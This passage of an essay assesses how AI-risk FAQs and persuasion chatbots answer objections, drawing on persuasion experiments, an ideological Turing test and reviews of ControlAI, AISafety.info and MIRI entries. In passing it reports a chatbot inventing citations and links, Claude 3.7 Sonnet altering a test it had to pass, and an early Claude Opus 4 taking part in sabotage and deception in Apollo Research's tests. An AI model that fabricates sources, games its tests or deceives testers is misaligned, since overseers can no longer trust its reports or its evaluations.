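Two-sided messages can also help people resist later persuasion. McGuire cites a 1953 experiment by Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis, in which people who had heard both sides resisted opposing propaganda better than people who had heard only one. His own results suggest that when a message combines refutations with supporting arguments, the refutations help people resist the arguments they address, and the supporting arguments help against new ones.

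A bare warning contains neither part, but researchers have still assumed that it makes people harder to persuade. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, point out that experimenters usually don't tell participants that a persuasive message is coming, partly to maximize the message's effect. If warnings do make people harder to persuade, evidential preemption could work on people even if Butzer is right that it gives them no good reason to ignore what they hear next.

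### Alexander's five texts

Alexander's experiment tested an actual AI risk FAQ. In his invitation on Slate Star Codex, he welcomed everyone, and "especially especially people who think it's stupid or don't care about it". Participants read one of five texts, depending on the last digit of their birth date:

- 0 or 1: *The AI Revolution*, from the blog Wait But Why
- 2 or 3: a draft of Alexander's own *Superintelligence FAQ*
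- 4 or 5: Lyle Cantor's *Russell, Bostrom, And The Risk Of AI*
- 6 or 7: an essay by Michael Cohen on extinction risk from AI
- 8 or 9: *Maybe We Do Not Live In A Simulation*, by the physicist Sean Carroll, which is not about AI risk and served as a placebo

The last digit of a birth date should be unrelated to opinions about AI, so the groups should have been similar at the start. Alexander removed anything that identified the authors. Two thirds of participants had no idea who had written their text, and only about 10% were fairly sure. About 70% said they had finished the text, and another 22% had read at least half.

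The main question was how concerned people were about AI risk overall, on a scale from 1 to 10. Only about half of the 3,627 participants answered it both before and after reading, because Alexander worried that people might stick to their first answer or guess what he wanted. He reported on Slate Star Codex that answering beforehand made no noticeable difference. Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points. The four AI risk texts did significantly better than the placebo but did not differ significantly from one another.

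Participants also rated how likely separate steps in the argument were. The average rating rose from 6.4 to 6.8 for a superintelligent AI turning hostile, and from 6.8 to 7.1 for a hostile one defeating humanity. Participants were initially more doubtful that human-level AI would arrive before 2100, and that rating rose only from 5.7 to 5.9.

So answering a reader's questions one by one had no clear advantage over an ordinary essay. If anything, Alexander found his FAQ somewhat underrepresented among people whose concern rose by three points or more, and he recommended the Wait But Why essay. But the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. With five equal groups of about 725 people each and ratings with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, chance alone could produce a gap between two texts of about a quarter of a point, which is half the size of the whole effect.

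Most of the blog's regular readers already knew the debate well, so newcomers might have responded more strongly. The roughly 1,000 participants who were only a little familiar with the subject became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 overall. Alexander didn't consider these figures very different, given the smaller sample.

A month later, about two thirds of the effect remained, but only 2,347 people answered the second survey. One commenter wondered whether people who disliked the subject had dropped out, which would mean the essays hadn't persuaded anyone. Alexander replied that the original rise happened within a single sitting, before anyone could drop out. That answers the commenter's main point, although dropout could still have distorted the estimate of how much of the effect lasted.

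Another commenter suspected that politeness had affected the results. Participants could tell what conclusion an AI risk essay was meant to support, and many liked Alexander, so they might have agreed a little more readily. Alexander answered that some placebo readers had seemed puzzled about what their essay had to do with AI. This shows that they hadn't recognised it as a placebo, but it doesn't rule out politeness among the people who read the other four essays.

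The experiment also did not show readers a critic's reply. Alexander measured how far the texts persuaded people, but McGuire had found that a text can be good at strengthening a belief and poor at protecting it from counterarguments. We therefore don't know whether readers of the FAQ would have resisted a good counterargument better or worse than readers of the Wait But Why essay, or whether they would have judged it more or less fairly.

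Alexander, writing under his real name, Scott Siskind, later proposed the term "epistemic inoculation" with the philosopher Adam Piovarchy in *Epistemic Health, Epistemic Immunity and Epistemic Inoculation* (2023). Epistemic inoculation happens when social, political or cultural processes make people immune to certain kinds of thinking, such as questioning particular ideas.

Newer tests of AI risk messages have measured persuasion too. One group asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, both before and after they read an opinion piece or watched a video. It counted people as converted if they added AI to the list or moved it up, and reported conversion rates of roughly 30% to 65%. But people who have just read or watched something about AI are likely to think of AI when they write the second list, whether or not it convinced them.

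### Chatbots that answer each person's objection

An FAQ author has to guess what readers will object to, whereas a chatbot can ask them. In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, Mikhail Samin (2025) announced a chatbot that uses this approach to argue that AI threatens humanity's existence. ("X-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing people of this.) Samin had discussed the danger with people ranging from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff, and found that their questions usually showed what information they were missing. The chatbot supplies that information automatically, and users can say if an answer doesn't satisfy them and get another.

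After a message, the chatbot asks how helpful it was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The AI Safety and Governance Fund, the nonprofit that offers the chatbot, says the scale runs from 0 to 10. Samin reported 24 ratings, with an average of 4.46 and a median of 5. The fund concludes that users on average "moved nearly halfway toward having their minds completely changed".

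The ratings don't show that the replies changed people's minds. The question is about helpfulness, but the top answer is about changing one's mind, so someone who found the reply fairly useful and kept all their opinions could still have given it a 5. One person who gave a 0 explained that they had already been convinced. There was no comparison group, and Samin himself worried that people who leave ratings may not be typical users.

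The chatbot also made things up. A user called titotal found that it had attributed a figure of 69% and a quotation to a real paper that contained neither, and that its links led nowhere. Samin admitted that it invents links, which a notice on the page warns about. He pointed out that in the same exchange it had said that surveys don't show most researchers expecting extinction, and added that most conversations are about arguments instead of surveys. His defence is fair but incomplete, because nobody checks a chatbot's answer before the user reads it, as an editor can with an FAQ entry.

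Another commenter asked whether the same method could persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. Samin answered that the method depends on being right. He also said that he was sharing the chatbot's instructions only with a few organisations he trusted, because somebody could alter them to argue for anything. If that risk is real, the method depends less on being right than he hopes.

AISafety.info's team has a different difficulty with its own chatbot, which is getting it to be curious about what users think. A language model pushed to take an interest tends to flatter users and agree with them, but when the team prevents this, it tends to keep its original view. A user of Samin's chatbot ran into the second problem after telling it that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five chambers loaded instead of six, and that this was still a very dumb idea. The chatbot kept arguing that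 the sixth was loaded too, although the user already agreed with nearly everything else it said.

A chatbot can be persuasive without being curious. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a person, and then rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts were no more persuasive than the others.

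The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of claims it made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

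If FAQ readers respond to the number of answers as participants in the experiments did, a long list could convince them even if many of its replies were poor. This is a guess, since the experiments were about conversations on policy and donations to charity, and a page of text may affect people differently.

Most of the persuasion didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

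### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested whether people judge a strong objection less fairly after reading an AI risk FAQ. McGuire presented defenses of people's beliefs and then attacked those beliefs, but measured only how much the beliefs changed. Alexander didn't present an objection after his texts. The misinformation researchers measured something like fairness, but in how people judged headlines and short statements.

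An experiment could combine what each of them did. Researchers would recruit newcomers to the subject and, as a separate sample, committed supporters, who already trust the authors of such lists. Each participant would read one of four texts of similar length:

- the claim that AI cannot have goals, with a full reply
- the same claim, with only an assurance that experts have dealt with it
- a case for the risk thesis that mentions no objections
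- an article on an unrelated subject

A week later, all participants would read Grace's argument about weak pseudo-agents in her own words, a poor objection on the same topic, and one strong and one poor argument for the risk thesis. A panel of believers and sceptics would have agreed beforehand on which arguments were strong. Participants would restate each argument, rate its quality, and say what was wrong with it. The panel would grade these answers without knowing which text each participant had read earlier.

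The restatement would show which people mistake Grace's argument for the claim that AI cannot have goals. Their ratings would not be judgments of her argument.

Suppose that people who read the unrelated article give Grace's argument 7 out of 10 and the poor objection 4. If readers of the full reply give them 7 and 2, the FAQ has taught them to tell good objections from bad ones. Ratings of 5 and 2 would suggest that they have become more suspicious of objections in general, and their ratings of the arguments for the thesis would show whether they have become equally critical of their own side. If they give both objections a 4, they can no longer tell the two apart, which would support the critics most strongly.

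A lower rating for Grace's argument could be fair, because a reader might have learned enough from the FAQ to find a real gap in the argument. The panel would need to look at the reasons as well as the ratings. Researchers could also compare the full reply with the bare assurance that an answer exists. If both lowered the rating equally, readers would be reacting more to the assurance than to the answer.

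Researchers would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between them. If a third of the participants failed to return, as in Alexander's experiment, researchers would have to start with about 600 per text, or 2,400 newcomers and 2,400 supporters for four texts. Alexander got 3,627 participants by asking his blog's readers.

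## How to tell whether an FAQ engages with an objection

Nobody needs thousands of participants to judge a single FAQ entry. Critics and defenders agree that some entries deal with an objection and others only appear to, so they could also agree on how to tell them apart. Six questions cover most of what the two sides have asked for:

1. Does the author quote the objection from someone who holds it?
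2. Would that person accept the author's wording?
3. Does the reply concede anything?
4. Does the author say what would change the answer?
5. Is the entry dated, and does the author revise it?
6. Are the facts in it right?

A believer and a sceptic could assess the same FAQ entry without agreeing on whether AI is dangerous. They are most likely to disagree about whether the objection is worded fairly, because authors tend to think their own wording is fair.

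### Caplan's test

In a 2011 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to test whether people understand views they oppose. Paul Krugman, also an economist, had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but that conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan suggested that he join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan called this an ideological Turing test, after the test in which a computer tries to pass for human.

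An FAQ author could run the test on paper by collecting five short statements of an objection from people who hold it, adding the FAQ's version, and asking 30 other people who hold it to pick out the one written by an outsider. Guessing would produce about five correct answers. Ten or more would happen by luck only about one time in 50, so the author would then have good reason to rewrite the objection. The judges have to hold the view themselves because other people may be easier to fool. One commenter under Caplan's post suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool liberals much more easily than conservatives, and an FAQ author who asks only colleagues whether the wording is fair has the same problem.

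Another commenter saw no need to study opponents so closely, arguing that someone can reject a proof that one equals five without finding the step that divides by zero. A third replied that they had once dismissed conservatism and libertarianism this way, and had changed their mind only after giving up the habit. An FAQ author doesn't have to answer every crank, but one who prints an objection and a reply has already decided that the objection is worth answering.

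### Three entries

ControlAI's *Handling Common Reactions* gives supporters a script for "This sounds like science fiction". AISafety.info's *What about people misusing AI?* is for readers who worry more about misuse than about AI escaping control. MIRI's *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* is an entry in the IABIED supplement.

| | ControlAI | AISafety.info | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes someone who holds the objection | No | No | Names two people, quotes neither |
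| Wording a holder would accept | Yes, but without reasons | Yes, but without reasons | In the title, but not later on |
| Concedes something | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says what would change the answer | No | No | No |
| Dated and revised | No date | No date, but revised | No date |
| Facts right | Mostly not | Yes | Mostly |

### ControlAI's failed predictions

ControlAI advises supporters to "acknowledge the concern" but doesn't suggest any wording. It tells them to show what AI can do now and to mention technologies that experts once dismissed. In its examples, Thomas Watson of IBM supposedly predicted in 1943 that the world would buy "maybe five computers", Digital Equipment Corporation founder Ken Olsen supposedly said in 1977 that nobody would want a computer at home, and the astronomer Simon Newcomb supposedly ruled out long-distance flight in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers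 flew.

Watson probably never said it. Fred Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, calls the line apocryphal in *Our Daily Bleg*. The earliest record he had found was in a 1981 book of misguided predictions. He quotes an IBM source who thinks people misunderstood what Thomas Watson Jr. told stockholders in April 1953. IBM had taken plans for a single model, the IBM 701, to about 20 possible customers, expecting five orders, and had received 18. The IEEE Computer Society attributes the line to Watson Jr.'s father instead, but marks it "probably apocryphal".

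The Olsen quotation is doubtful. Garson O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, traced it to a 1984 book whose authors heard it in 1982 from David Ahl, whose plan for Digital to sell a personal computer Olsen had blocked. In 2000, Olsen called the quotation ridiculous and said he had kept computers at home almost from the start. He said he had objected to a computer that controlled everything in the house, down to recording what people took from the refrigerator at night. Snopes accepts this and calls the popular version an "out-of-context misinterpretation". O'Toole also found what may be a better example, though he had not yet checked it in print. In about 1983, Olsen apparently told *Business Week* that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business".

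Newcomb did write the sentence about flight, but it isn't in his 1901 essay, *Is the Airship Coming?* Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* traces the sentence to a 1906 book, which would put it after the Wrights' first flight. It may be older, because in October 1903, two months before they flew, Newcomb published an article with the same title as the book's chapter.

In the 1901 essay, Newcomb objected to arguments like ControlAI's. He expected that anyone who doubted flying machines would hear about philosophers who had wrongly called things impossible. He wrote that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" was an unsound inference when applied to a wonder that people had long sought and never found. His counterexample was squaring the circle, which mathematicians attempted for thousands of years before proving it impossible.

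Newcomb was wrong about flight but right about the inference, because a list of inventions that succeeded after experts dismissed them doesn't show how many others failed. Sceptics can produce a list of their own. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists the population bomb, peak oil and other catastrophes that never came. It should persuade readers about as much as ControlAI's list does.

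ControlAI also answers a different objection from the one some sceptics raise. CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence* says the idea of AI awakening and taking over "has been the plot of many films over the last century" and should be treated with a lot of scepticism. That scepticism is about whether AI would turn on people, but the stories about Watson and Newcomb show only that engineers can build things experts didn't expect. Examples of what current AI can do would be more relevant, but ControlAI suggests none.

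Elsewhere on the page, ControlAI has supporters say that AI companies are "probably 2-3 years away" from systems that match or exceed people at most tasks. The page has no date, so a supporter could repeat the line for ten years without noticing that the forecast had failed.

### A fair argument can still be wrong

Newcomb's own case against flying machines does well on several of the tests. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he points out that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing surface by only four. He reports Alexander Graham Bell's answer, that an inventor could in effect combine many small machines instead of enlarging one, and concedes that this is "quite true". He also says he would change his mind given either a way of reversing gravity or a substance a hundred times as strong as steel together with some unsuspected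 new force.

An author can pass the tests and still be wrong, as he was. But his readers could tell where he had gone wrong, because aeroplanes flew without any of the discoveries he had thought necessary. They could also see that he hadn't revised the chapter after the Wrights' flight, although many people still doubted the brothers' reports in 1906.

### AISafety.info on misuse

AISafety.info's answer begins with the example of fire, which people can use to cook food or burn down a village. It grants that misuse of AI could cause global harm, then points out that fires can also spread and reactors can melt down by accident. The editors conclude that people need to both stop bad actors and solve the alignment problem.

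The facts are sound and the concession is real, but the editors don't say why anyone would consider misuse the main concern. One reason might be that a terrorist could do catastrophic damage with an AI still far too weak to escape control, so people should deal with misuse first. Someone who thinks this can agree that both dangers exist and still want to know which deserves more money this year.

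The editors could also have said what would change their answer. Their case depends on the claim that nobody currently knows how to specify safe goals and get highly advanced systems to follow them. If researchers learned how, misuse might well become the larger danger.

The entry does better on revision. An earlier version was titled *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?* The editors have since cut its opening sentence, that misuse is a problem with every powerful technology, and added a reference to AI "escaping human control". The new title sounds less defensive, but it also drops the claim that misuse is the *real* concern, which was the part that needed an argument. Some companion answers to the earlier version are more specific. The surveillance answer, for example, explains the security expert Bruce Schneier's argument that AI lets governments search everyone's calls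 and camera footage cheaply, and its account of who can use the most advanced models is marked "as of early 2024".

AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* sets a standard for cases like this. The editors say they want the content to match what AI safety researchers generally think. Where those researchers disagree a good deal, the editors "attempt to represent all of the major positions". The published policy is almost identical to its draft.

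This policy covers disagreement among AI safety researchers, but it doesn't commit the editors to representing people who think those researchers are all mistaken, whom FAQ authors most often have to answer. The misuse entry falls short even within the field, since safety researchers disagree about which danger to tackle first. Leaving out less common positions is easier to defend. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. By his own account, all the other speakers at the event accepted the distinction, so a short introduction can reasonably omit his view.

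Other pages on the site are uneven too. AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* says that some top researchers want to ban technologies such as superintelligence, while others, "and perhaps unsurprisingly the AI companies themselves, disagree". The aside hints at a motive, but the sentence gives no reason for the disagreement. *What are some other introductions to AI safety?*, by contrast, points readers to a separate document of counterarguments and warns that some of the introductions are more than five years old.

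### MIRI on divided experts

MIRI names Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng as scientists who reject its view. It advises readers to compare the arguments on both sides, and concedes that disagreement among experts doesn't establish the book's thesis. It then argues that experts in a mature field would not be this divided about how a machine works. MIRI doesn't find the field's immaturity reassuring, because companies can grow more powerful AI systems without understanding them. With most other technologies, people who lack understanding can't build a dangerous version.

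This is a proper argument, and a sceptic could accept much of it, but the comparison MIRI uses to support it is weaker. MIRI says that roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe. That claim is about what a war would do, and the scientists might still have disagreed widely about whether one would happen. Similarly, AI experts might nearly all agree that a superintelligence bent on killing everyone would be a catastrophe, but much of their disagreement is about whether anyone will build one.

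MIRI next imagines physicists who grow nuclear bombs without knowing how they work. Two thirds of the most decorated physicists warn that the radiation may kill distant civilians, and ask people to look at their arguments. The rest reply, "That sounds ridiculous!" and complain that somebody is always predicting doom. MIRI has just pointed out that two of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for founding modern AI are worried and that the third, LeCun, is not, so readers will take the foolish reply as his. If that reply were mixed with five statements by actual sceptics, other sceptics would probably spot it at once as the invented one.

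MIRI also says that some eminent scientists dismiss the concerns "without articulating much in the way of counterargument". That may be true of particular scientists, but a newcomer could easily conclude that sceptics have written little worth reading. MIRI's entry mentions neither Grace nor *AI as Normal Technology*, although either would help readers compare the two sides, as the entry advises.

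MIRI also doesn't say what pattern of expert opinion would have reassured it. It says the lack of consensus is "not evidence that things are fine". But if nearly all experts had endorsed the risk thesis, MIRI would surely have treated that as support, so the lack of consensus has to count at least a little against the thesis.

### A list written by sceptics

Sceptics also publish stock replies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes technological progress, answered five "myths" about AI in a report whose title begins *"It's Going to Kill Us!"* ITIF (2016) maintains that AI systems are "no different than shovels or tractors".

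ITIF's first myth is that AI will destroy most jobs, which it says "many now argue." It replies that AI will modestly raise productivity growth without affecting the overall number of jobs or the unemployment rate. This reply is definite enough to test, because a lasting rise in unemployment caused by AI would refute it. The report is dated June 2016, so readers can see how old the forecast is. ITIF does better on both points than the three entries by believers.

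It does worse on fairness. "No effect" is no concession to people who worry about jobs, and Yoshua Bengio is unlikely to accept "It's going to kill us!" as a statement of his view. The comparison with shovels was weak even in 2016, and it is weaker now that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has altered a test it was supposed to pass. A short version of the list, HuffPost's *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the critics of AI as "driven by fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance", which is source discrediting in Begby's sense.

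In its piece on doom, CSIS writes of people who warn of extinction, "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not," and then turns to why they would make such claims. PauseAI's rebuttals of sceptics are short, but they give reasons.

A sceptic can also engage properly. In Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, a blogger who had explained why they no longer believed in AI doom responded to the best criticisms readers had sent. They reported changing their mind about one part of the argument and holding more firmly to another.

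### One entry rewritten

ControlAI's script on science fiction has the most to gain from a rewrite. An entry that aimed to pass all six tests might read:

> "This sounds like science fiction." (December 2026) CSIS, a Washington think tank, says that AI taking over the world "has been the plot of many films over the last century", that we should be very sceptical, and that researchers are divided on whether AI will ever be able to plan and deceive on its own. Films are not evidence, and some people probably do fear AI because of them. But a story can describe a real danger, so it is better to look at what AI systems do. In 2025, the safety lab Apollo Research tested an early version of the model Claude Opus 4, which fairly readily took part in sabotage and deception when its instructions invited it to. These tests were artificial, and the model's developer believed the released version behaved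 much like other models. Deceiving a tester is also far from taking over the world. We think a superintelligence could deceive people in ways they could not catch or undo, but nobody has built one, so we cannot prove it. We would worry much less if independent testers examined several new generations of AI, each more capable than the last, and found no deception that its makers had not asked for. We will print replies from readers who think we have missed the point.

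CSIS would still have to confirm that the wording is fair, and ControlAI would have to decide whether it could honestly sign the last paragraph. Campaigners may hesitate to name a result that would make them worry less, because opponents will remind them of it if it occurs.

The rewrite is also nearly twice as long, at about 230 words instead of 125. AISafety.info has more than 300 articles, so adding 100 words to each would mean writing another 30,000 words. Somebody also has to keep the entry up to date, because the Apollo test is from 2025 and will soon look as dated as the rat example in Alexander's FAQ.

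The rewrite may persuade fewer people, though nobody has tested this. ControlAI's original contains six checkable claims, all of which seem to favour its side, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The rewrite has about five checkable claims in almost twice the space, and some of them help the sceptic. It also admits that ControlAI can't prove its main point, and experiments on two-sided messages give no reason to expect that leaving a doubt unanswered will persuade people. The story about five computers is funnier and easier to remember than anything in the rewrite, but it will backfire with a listener who knows that Watson probably never said it.

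A supporter can't recite 230 words to a friend over dinner. They could say that films prove nothing either way and that testers have caught AI models deceiving people, then ask what would convince the friend that the danger was more than a story. This shorter version leaves out the quotation, the date and most of the concessions, but the friend can object to the wording straight away.
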